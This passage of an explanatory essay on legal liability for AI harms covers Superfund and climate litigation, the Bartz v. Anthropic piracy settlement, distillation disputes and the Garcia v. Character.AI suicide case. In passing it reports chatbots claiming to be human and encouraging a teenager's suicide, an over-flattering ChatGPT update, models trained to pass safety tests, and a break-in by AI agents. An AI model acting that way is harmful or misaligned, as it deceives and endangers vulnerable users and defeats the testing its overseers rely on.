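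The broad liability led to a great deal of litigation. In *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (1992), Jan Acton and Lloyd Dixon of the research organisation RAND found that insurers had spent 88% of their Superfund money on lawyers and other transaction costs, partly to dispute whether old policies covered the clean-up. Large industrial companies, which were doing more of the cleaning, spent 21%. Companies that the EPA had pursued sued others for a share, including a restaurant owner in Gettysburg who had sent ordinary rubbish to a landfill. The clean-up was also slow. In 2024 the national priority list still had about 1,300 sites, and the EPA had removed roughly 450 others.

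Defenders answer that shared liability pushes companies to find other polluters, at lower cost than officials could, and that the companies responsible have paid for about 70% of clean-ups. Lawmakers and judges have also softened its harshest effects. Congress exempted very small contributors in 2002, and in 2009 the Supreme Court accepted a split of costs that left two railway companies owing only 9%. The case for strict liability is strongest where a company profited from the dumping, and weakest where an owner bought the land later without knowing about the dumping.

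### Climate suits, from emissions to deception

Greenhouse gases turned the old problem of mixed smoke into a worldwide one. In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five electricity producers for public nuisance. The companies emitted 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, which was 10% of the US total from human activity but 2.5% of the world's. The plaintiffs wanted a federal judge to cap each company's emissions and then lower the cap every year for at least a decade.

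The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim without dissent in 2011. It held that the Clean Air Act had displaced any right to such an order under federal judge-made law, because Congress had given the decision to the EPA. Judges cannot commission scientific studies or invite public comment on a draft rule, and they see only the evidence that the parties present. Judge Bergan had given much the same reasons in 1970, but the 2011 ruling went further, because the claim would fail even if the EPA decided to set no limits.

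The EPA issued a plan for existing power plants in 2015. According to FindLaw's summary of *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the agency could regulate individual plants but could not require a shift to other kinds of energy. More recently the EPA has disavowed its authority over greenhouse gases, although the states had lost their lawsuit because the agency had that authority.

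A federal appeals court had meanwhile applied the 2011 ruling to a lawsuit by an Alaskan village that asked for damages instead of an emissions cap. Later plaintiffs therefore sued companies that produce and sell fuel, relied on state law, and stressed what those companies had told the public.

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. They allege that the companies knew for decades that burning their products would change the climate, and that they misled the public about it. They want money for fighting wildfires, managing floods and drought, and repairing buildings. The Colorado Supreme Court (2025) noted that Boulder does not seek to stop oil and gas operations or enforce emission controls, and it held that federal law did not block the claims. According to the National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*,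 the Colorado judges saw the suit as being about deceptive conduct and fuel production. Two of the seven judges dissented, arguing that state claims should not proceed unless the Clean Air Act positively authorises them, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Colorado Supreme Court Blesses Climate Case*.

The change of category is only partial. The Colorado judges discussed five claims: public nuisance, private nuisance, trespass, unjust enrichment and civil conspiracy. None is a deception claim by name. Boulder's complaint also included a claim under the state's consumer protection statute, according to Legal Planet's *Guide to Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*.

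A deception claim also doesn't remove the difficulty of proving causation. It gives Boulder better evidence of fault, such as what the companies knew and advertised. But Boulder would still have to show that the deception led people to burn more fuel, and that the extra fuel contributed to its floods and fires. Scientists can increasingly estimate how much warming raised the odds of a particular extreme event, which helps with the second step but not the first.

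The US Supreme Court agreed in February 2026 to hear the companies' appeal. The issue is whether federal law precludes state claims for injuries from the effects of worldwide emissions on the climate (*Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County*, 2026). The justices added the question of whether they had jurisdiction at this early stage. Both sides argued the case on 5 October, and much of the argument was about the category of harm. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices, "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers" (Drugmand, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, 2026). Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly raised the Court's interstate pollution cases. Justice Elena Kagan compared the misrepresentation claims with those against tobacco and opioid manufacturers, but also suggested that Boulder's theory of injury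 depended on excessive emissions.

Kagan identified the weak point in Boulder's case. Boulder accuses the companies of deception, but the injury it describes comes from pollution. A plaintiff has more freedom in choosing how to describe the wrongdoing than in choosing how to describe the injury.

The companies also argue that a large enough award would control emissions the way a regulation does. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, replies in the Legal Planet guide that damages set no standard for anyone outside the case. He cites *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though federal rules governed nuclear safety. Camacho's legal point is sound, but the practical difference between damages and regulation shrinks when dozens of governments sue the same few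 companies for billions of dollars.

The case was still undecided in late 2026. KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reported that the Court would take several months. According to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*, the justices seemed reluctant to hold that the Constitution forbids such suits but doubted whether the suits could succeed. Justice Samuel Alito withdrew a week before the argument, so the Court could tie four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The Court could also decide that it lacks jurisdiction and let the case continue in Colorado. A broad ruling for the companies could end more than two dozen similar suits.

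One outcome Camacho describes would depend on the harm category. The justices could hold that Colorado may not apply its law to emissions in other states, but leave intact the claims about marketing and concealment within Colorado. Boulder could then pursue a case for deception but not for pollution, and would probably have a smaller claim for damages.

### Conditions for a permit system

Visible disasters helped turn pollution from a private dispute into a regulated activity. After Donora, the London smog of 1952 killed at least 4,000 people, and in 1969 an oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, and a polluted river caught fire in Cleveland, Ohio. But 22 years passed between Donora and the Clean Air Act of 1970, so disasters alone were not enough. Regulators also needed something they could measure with an instrument, such as the sulphur dioxide in a chimney, and people who could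 take the readings. The federal government had been paying for air pollution research since 1955, so the EPA inherited scientists and data when it opened in December 1970.

AI harms share the first condition in part. The deaths described in Florida's complaint and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents received wide publicity. However, the Donora smog affected a whole town at once, whereas a harmful chatbot conversation happens in private. The largest feared AI disasters have not happened yet, and a rule adopted only after one would come too late.

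Measurement is the condition AI most clearly lacks. Officials can count the computing power a developer used to train a model, but this is only a rough indicator of danger, and thresholds based on it quickly become outdated, as those in the 1990s export controls on computers did. Testers can also record how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to a fixed set of questions. This is closer to an emission reading, but the result depends on the questions, and a developer can train a model to pass. Several countries have government testers, but they often rely on companies for access to models, while an EPA inspector has a legal right to enter a plant.

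Some AI harms need a permit system less than smog did, because their victims can more easily prove what caused the harm. A chatbot that encourages a suicide leaves a transcript that identifies the product and the user, whereas Los Angeles residents could not tell whose exhaust they had breathed. A gradual decline in the reliability of online information is much more like smog, though nobody has an instrument to measure it.

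## Theft and the Anthropic book settlement

Unlike the victims of smog, the writers who sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, could show who was responsible, because the company had kept the evidence. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate collections, along with catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs for the two largest. The novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* in August 2024. They sued for copyright infringement, the main claim US law offers writers who say an AI company stole their books.

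### Where the copies came from

*Order on Fair Use* (2025), by Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup wrote that it could have bought books but "preferred to steal them". From 2024 it bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put both the pirated and the scanned copies in a library it meant to keep forever, and engineers selected books from it to train language models.

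Anthropic argued that all this copying was for training, and that training was fair use. Alsup agreed about training. He accepted for the sake of argument that the models had memorised the authors' books almost word for word. But filters kept such text from reaching Claude's users, and the authors did not allege that any of Claude's answers had infringed their copyright. He compared the models to people who read the classics, remember them and write something new, and who aren't expected to pay each time they recall a book. He also allowed the scanning, because each digital copy replaced a printed one that Anthropic had paid for.

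Judge Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library. The company had kept books it had decided never to train on, so training could not excuse the whole collection. He doubted that training could excuse piracy even if a company deleted each pirated book immediately after training on it, but he did not have to decide that.

The source of a file therefore mattered more than its use. Anthropic could buy a second-hand paperback of a Bartz novel and train a model on it without owing her anything. If it downloaded the same novel from LibGen, it was liable even if it never trained a model on the copy. Claude's behaviour mattered little, except for whether it reproduced the authors' text. Whether its answers were accurate or dangerous was irrelevant to the claim.

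### What the authors received

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the three writers to represent the owners of other books from LibGen and PiLiMi, but only on the piracy claims. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out that his ruling on training therefore binds only the three named plaintiffs. The piracy claims were due for trial in December 2025, but Anthropic agreed in August to settle for $1.5 billion plus interest.

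The settlement covers 482,460 works. US copyright law lets owners choose statutory damages, and the table compares the possible awards with the settlement.

| Measure | Per work | All 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for innocent infringement | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before costs | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
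| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum award and 2% of the $150,000 maximum. Some authors objected that it was too small. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, rejected their objections in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (20 July 2026). She reasoned that the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a verdict of many billions could have been vulnerable on appeal. Her reasoning is sound, but it shows that the maximum award is a poor guide to what an author's claim is worth.

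Owners claimed 440,490 works. Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to $101.6 million, and other costs bring the total deductions to about $122.5 million. That leaves $3,127 for each claimed work, according to a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). For most trade books the default is an equal split with the publisher, so an author would get about $1,560. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

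The first instalment is $2,203.56 per work, about 70% of the total. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website scheduled it for the week of 23 November 2026, and Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reported that money was reaching authors that week. Anthropic must pay the remaining $450 million into the fund within 30 days of its mid-November stock market listing. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates the second instalment at about $930 per work. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms left out of the fee award have appealed. A class member who objected to the payments and to the exclusion of unregistered books also filed a notice of appeal, but the payments went ahead.

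Many owners got nothing because a book qualified only if its copyright had been registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Some authors lost their share because their publisher had never registered the book. One novelist told the judge that 40 of her books, all under a single registration, counted as one work. These limits follow from the rules on statutory damages and have little to do with who was wronged.

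The settlement strongly deters piracy. At $15 each, seven million books would have cost Anthropic about $105 million, a fourteenth of what it agreed to pay. A company facing that choice again would buy the books, but the settlement gives it no reason to train on fewer of them.

### Files destroyed, models kept

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and all copies made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve evidence. It does not have to change or delete any model. Some class members asked for the deletion of models, credit for sources in Claude's answers, licensing schemes or an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies it allows.

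Anthropic also stated that no part of the two collections was in the training data of any commercially released model. Alsup had found that the company trained some models on parts of the pirated collections, and both statements can be true if those models were never released commercially. If so, deleting the released versions of Claude would have been a poor remedy for the wrong, even though many people describe the $1.5 billion as payment for Claude's training.

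Class members gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying, including past training on their books. They kept claims over Claude's answers and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits.

Another judge could go further, because the Copyright Act allows the destruction of infringing copies and of the equipment used to make them. The *New York Times* has asked for the destruction of models in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Whether a model counts as a copy is disputed. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was an infringing copy, because the model did not store Getty's photographs. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised, and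 ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, on an injunction and damages. The two judgments concerned different models and different laws, but they suggest that a remedy against a model depends on proof of memorisation.

### Consent, payment and disclosure

Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes the case as one of dozens that copyright owners have brought. Many of these owners want control over future training as well as money for past copying. In January 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative industry groups, launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation" with support from about 800 artists and asked AI companies to license the work they use.

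The meaning of consent depends on what happens when an owner does nothing. European Union law lets companies with lawful access to a work copy it for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. The UK government proposed a similar opt-out in December 2024. Only 3% of those who answered its consultation preferred that option, while 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case. Respondents were self-selected and creative groups had campaigned hard, so these figures mostly measure anger in the creative industries. The government nevertheless said in March 2026 that it no longer preferred the opt-out. An opt-out has the same weakness as notice and consent in privacy law, since it treats silence as agreement.

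Licences work best for owners of large catalogues. Anthropic staff emailed major publishers about licences in 2024 and then let the conversations lapse, while another technology company soon reached a deal with one of them. Individual writers can rarely negotiate such deals, so some campaigners favour collective licences, in which one body collects royalties and divides them among its members. Sweden's music rights society, STIM, launched one for AI in September 2025. That December, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory version. Under the proposal, owners could not stop AI companies from training on works the companies had lawfully accessed, but the companies would pay royalties to a central body.

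Writers who call AI training "theft" may mainly want payment, or they may object to training altogether. The first group might accept the Indian plan, but the second would see it as legalised taking. The US Copyright Office instead recommended, in a pre-publication report of May 2025, letting voluntary licensing develop before the government intervened.

All of these remedies require copyright owners to know which works a company used. The TRAIN Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate, would let copyright owners demand a developer's training records if they suspect it used their work. Since 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, including its sources or owners and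 whether it contains copyrighted or personal information.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. It argued that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. It also argued that publishing details of its datasets would destroy their value as trade secrets, and so take its property without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its alleged trade secrets too generally.

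xAI's property argument looks weak against a law that asks only for a summary. A summary can also be too vague to help authors. A developer that reports using "publicly available web data" tells a novelist nothing about her own book. The Bartz plaintiffs learned what Anthropic had downloaded because litigation gave them access to its files, and a summary of this kind would probably not have revealed it.

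### When AI companies are the victims

AI companies make similar accusations when rivals train on their models' answers, a technique called *distillation*. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

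Authors ask for licences and royalties, but compensation barely comes up in complaints about distillation. Anthropic said it was improving its detection of distillation campaigns, tightening account checks and sharing technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for US export controls on advanced chips. These remedies treat distillation as a security problem. Anthropic was partly concerned about safety, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons.

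The legal basis for calling distillation theft is weak. US copyright protects only works with a human author, so most chatbot answers have no copyright owner. OpenAI's terms also give users whatever rights exist in the answers they receive. The companies must rely mainly on their terms of service, which forbid customers from building competing models, and on laws against fraud and unauthorised access to computers.

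Musk replied to Anthropic's accusation by saying the company had itself stolen training data on a massive scale. The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair. If learning from a novelist's published prose is lawful, it is hard to see why learning from Claude's prose should be theft. But Alsup had distinguished between learning from a text and obtaining it unlawfully, and Anthropic's complaint about fake accounts fits that distinction. A customer who signed up honestly and then trained a rival model would have broken a contract, but few people would call that stealing.

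The companies have an advantage over authors. Anthropic provides a service, so it can impose terms on each user, whereas a novelist who sells a paperback has no contract with whoever scans it.

### Whether training is theft

The best case for the word "theft" is that Anthropic saved money by using other people's work, without asking them, to build a commercial product. Alsup found that the company valued books like the plaintiffs' for the quality of their writing. It could have trained its models without them by paying staff writers and editors to produce good examples, but that would have cost more. Human readers also use other people's work, but a reader cannot produce thousands of competing books in a week.

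Judge Vince Chhabria made that last point two days after Alsup's ruling, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another suit by authors. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases because a flood of AI writing could destroy the market for human writing. Meta still won because the plaintiffs had produced too little evidence of such harm.

One objection to the word "theft" is that copying does not remove anything from its owner. The US Supreme Court relied on this in *Dowling v. United States* (1985), when it overturned convictions for transporting stolen property in a case about bootleg Elvis Presley records. It reasoned that an infringer violates the owner's rights but does not take control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. Copyright also leaves facts, methods and style free for anyone to borrow, and much of what a model learns is of that kind. Strictly requiring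 consent might also help the richest AI companies, which can afford licences that a university or start-up cannot.

"Theft" describes the downloads well, but it describes training much less well unless a model has stored the work and can reproduce it. Chhabria's concern is serious, but it is about competition, and a remedy based on ownership will tend to miss the people that competition hurts. A romance novelist whose books Anthropic never copied can lose as many readers to AI-written romances as one whose books were copied.

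### Harms without an owner

If Anthropic had bought every book, there would have been no piracy claim to settle, but Claude could have behaved the same way. A model trained only on licensed text might still encourage a suicide or help someone attack a hospital's computers. The victims would have no copyright claim, because the harm did not involve copying their work.

Even the destruction of a model, the most drastic remedy in copyright law, depends on whether the developer infringed copyright rather than on whether the model is dangerous. A judge could order it for a harmless model that had memorised stolen novels, but not for a dangerous one whose developer had paid for all its data. Disclosure is a little more useful for safety. Testers could learn from a detailed list of training data whether a developer had included, say, laboratory methods for growing viruses, but they probably could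 not learn this from a high-level summary written for copyright owners.

Theft matters directly to one serious AI risk. Someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Existing law treats the developer as the victim, so the developer can sue or ask for a prosecution, but neither would recover the copied weights. The stolen model could also endanger members of the public, who own nothing that was taken. Protecting them would require a rule, in force before any harm occurs, on how securely developers must store their weights.

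## Defective products and the Character.AI case

Product liability law, unlike copyright, is mainly about safety. The best-known AI product liability case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia of Florida filed it in October 2024 after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14.

### What Garcia alleged

Character.AI lets people message chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or characters that users invent. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google, which refused to release an earlier chatbot of theirs, citing its safety and fairness policies. The 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to accept as true at that stage.

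Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys, and some of the conversations became romantic and sexual. Over the following months he spent more time alone and left his school's junior basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right now. The character encouraged him, and he took his life moments later.

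Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. Some of her complaints were about what the characters said, including their remarks about suicide. Others were about how the company had built the app. The app did not check users' ages or give them a way to report problems or exclude indecent content. Its characters also imitated people by saying "Uhm", displaying moving dots as if they were typing, and often insisting, when asked, that they were real.

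### What the judge decided

The defendants argued that Character.AI was not a product. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company said that strict liability covers tangible goods and that its chatbot was software. Judge Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products. In one earlier case, a mother could not bring a product claim over a video game that allegedly inspired a player to stab her son. But a Florida trial judge had treated the Lyft app as a product when a pedestrian claimed that its design distracted a driver.

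In May 2025 Judge Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Her distinction is clear for a missing age check but much less clear for a character that insists it is human, because that insistence is a design choice expressed in words. If a later judge had treated it as expression, Garcia would have lost one of her most important allegations.

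The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had once been allowed to assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive. Judge Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in a 2024 case that when an AI system decides what to remove from a website, perhaps no human has made an expressive choice. Her ruling was narrow because it left the defendants free to raise the argument again with better evidence.

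Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, while the others, including negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices, went ahead. Other courts don't have to follow the order, and no jury heard the evidence. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", as Dawn reported. Google and the founders joined the agreement, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The parties did not disclose the terms.

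### Why "product or service" matters

In most US states the seller of a defective product is strictly liable, while the provider of a service is liable only for carelessness. Whether something counts as a product also affects whom the victim can sue. Anyone who supplies a defective part can be liable for harm caused by the finished product, so Judge Conway let Garcia proceed against Google on the theory that it had contributed the underlying model and helped build it into the app. Product law also protects people who never bought the product. Florida's Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in 1976.

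Courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state let product claims proceed over particular platform features. The federal judge's feature-by-feature approach seems better, because one app can contain both a badly designed age check and a conversation protected as speech.

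Classifying a chatbot as a product matters less in design cases than the attention it gets suggests. Garcia's negligence claim survived without that classification, because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. Deciding whether a manufacturer should have chosen a safer design is also much like deciding whether it took reasonable care. The classification would matter most if a developer had tested a chatbot thoroughly and still missed a dangerous fault, because the victim would probably lose a negligence claim but might win under strict liability.

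### Three tests for one feature

In its suit against OpenAI, Florida pleaded three tests for a defective design. These tests can be applied to a single feature of Character.AI, its characters' insistence that they were real people.

The consumer expectations test asks whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The app's rating makes that consumer a child of 12 or a parent. Such a consumer would expect a character to play a role, but probably also expects the truth when a child seriously asks whether a real person is there. On Garcia's account, the app failed to meet that expectation, and Sewell believed Daenerys was real. The company could reply that its chats carried a notice that the characters' words were made up. The test also has a perverse effect, because once the public learns that chatbots often lie about being human, consumers expect less and the lying becomes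 easier to defend.

**Whether the risks outweigh the benefits.** Here the court weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the feature's benefits. The app had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which supports Garcia's side. Nobody has measured how often the feature contributes to a death, but if it did so for one user in a million, 20 people would die. Many adults enjoy immersive role play, but their enjoyment comes from the role play as a whole, and they would lose little of it if a character admitted to being software when someone sincerely asked. On this test the feature looks defective even if the risk is very small.

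**Whether a safer design was feasible.** The plaintiff must describe a specific alternative and show that the company could have used it at the time without spoiling the product, and that it would have prevented or reduced the harm. In this case the alternative is a character that briefly steps out of its role to say it is an AI. Other companies' chatbots already did this in 2023, so the technology existed. The company would have had to distinguish sincere questions from lines in a story, but a mistake would only have interrupted the story. It is much harder to show that this design would have prevented or reduced the harm, because people can love a character they know is fictional, and Sewell wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with this one. That would be easier to show for a reliable age check, which would have kept a 14-year-old out of the conversation.

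Florida's Supreme Court ruled in a 2015 asbestos case that a plaintiff does not have to prove that a safer alternative design existed, but many states require that proof. The same chatbot could therefore be found defective in one state but not in another.

### The company's changes

Calling a chatbot a defective product brings to mind the remedies manufacturers use for dangerous cars and toys. The table compares these remedies with the changes Character.AI made. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes most of those changes.

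| Remedy | What a private product suit offers | What Character.AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Damages that make the old design expensive | Replaced open-ended chat for under-18s with one-time stories and videos |
| Warnings | Damages for failure to warn | Added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources |
| Age limits | Support for the claim that a safer design existed | Barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025 |
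| Recall | Rarely available, since agencies usually order recalls | None, and adults kept the service |
| Compensation | Damages | Settled five cases on undisclosed terms |

Character.AI made the biggest changes itself, before any jury had found a defect. Lawsuits were probably one reason, but members of Congress and state officials were also pressing the company, so nobody can say how much of the redesign to credit to product law. Garcia had complained about missing age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms. The company went further than most of her design claims implied by ending the conversations for minors, but it left the mannerisms in place for adults.

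The pop-ups are the weakest remedy, because a boy who believes a character loves him may close them. Warnings to parents are more promising. Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers, and Judge Conway rejected the argument that she first had to show a history of heeding warnings.

Recall is simpler for software than for cars. A developer can withdraw a version of a chatbot from everyone at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. But a sudden withdrawal can distress people who depend on the chatbot, which is partly why Character.AI phased in its ban on minors over about four weeks.

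### What the bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Computing cost it $56.1 million in the first eight months of the year, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. The lawsuits probably hastened the bankruptcy, but the company was losing money without them. Its failure is therefore poor evidence for the earlier warning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

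The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of that is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). Disney will pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

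Character.AI's bankruptcy creates several problems for claimants. The filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", so the buyer would run the same app without owing anything for past injuries. The families would have to claim against the sale proceeds, and would normally be paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, the company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed. The two bids will raise roughly the same amount. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate it would lose more than $20 million between the filing and 31 December, when it plans to complete the sales.

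Families who settled in January are better off if the company paid them by mid-July, because a bankruptcy court can generally recover ordinary payments to creditors only if they were made in the 90 days before the filing. Any family still owed money is a creditor like the others.

A precedent from the bankruptcy of the carmaker General Motors could help any parents who have not yet connected a child's illness with the app. In 2016 a federal appeals court let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the company that had bought the business, because the old company had known of the fault and never notified them. Parents would have to show similar facts.

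The claim against Google may prove the most valuable part of Judge Conway's order, because Google has plenty of money and the pause on lawsuits during a bankruptcy does not usually protect other defendants. Garcia also alleged that Google's $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, which gave it a licence to Character.AI's model and brought the founders back to Google, left "a shell of a company". The bankruptcy two years later makes that allegation more plausible, although Character.AI raised money from advertising in the meantime. If courts had classed Character.AI as a service, plaintiffs would have lost the argument that Google supplied a defective part, though they could still have accused it of aiding and abetting.

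State attorneys general told the bankruptcy judge that the protection of minors and privacy had to be settled before any sale of user data (Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). The company now says the buyer will not receive any accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles much of what Judge Conway had to reason out. It defines software as a product, except free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Courts will have to decide when an updated chatbot becomes a new product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law.

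Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release and the needs of its intended users. Compensation covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive eases that burden.

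Suppose a French mother sues over a companion chatbot released in 2027. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her son's messages, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its safety tests and complaint records. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. It also presumes a defect if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.

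Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. A suicide would be hard to fit into this rule because it usually has several causes. She could turn to another provision, which requires her to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

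Disclosure is probably the most useful of these changes. Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them. In the United States, plaintiffs already get documents through pre-trial discovery, but many European courts have had no equivalent.

The directive gives an injured person a right to compensation, but no right to demand a redesign or recall, which other EU laws leave to regulators. When a liable company is insolvent, member states may use compensation schemes, preferably not financed by taxpayers. They aren't required to, so a French family could still end up in the same position as the claimants in Delaware.

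### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would make every AI system a product under federal law and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue its developer. Plaintiffs could seek damages and an injunction, so a private plaintiff could try to force a redesign. The US attorney general could also seek civil penalties.

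The bill covers careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and, under strict liability, unreasonably dangerous defects. A plaintiff alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not state this requirement for strict liability, so courts would have to decide whether it applies there too. Several provisions seem to address the disputes in *Garcia*. Developers could not treat a risk as obvious to someone under 18 without evidence, and terms of service could not waive the right to sue. If a developer was insolvent, the victim could sue the business that deployed its system. This rule would have done little for Character.AI's users, because the company developed and deployed the app itself.

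The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* objects that the bill would raise questions of fairness by applying to harm that occurred before its enactment. The bill has a good deal of support from families' lawyers but is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate then.

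### Objections and replies

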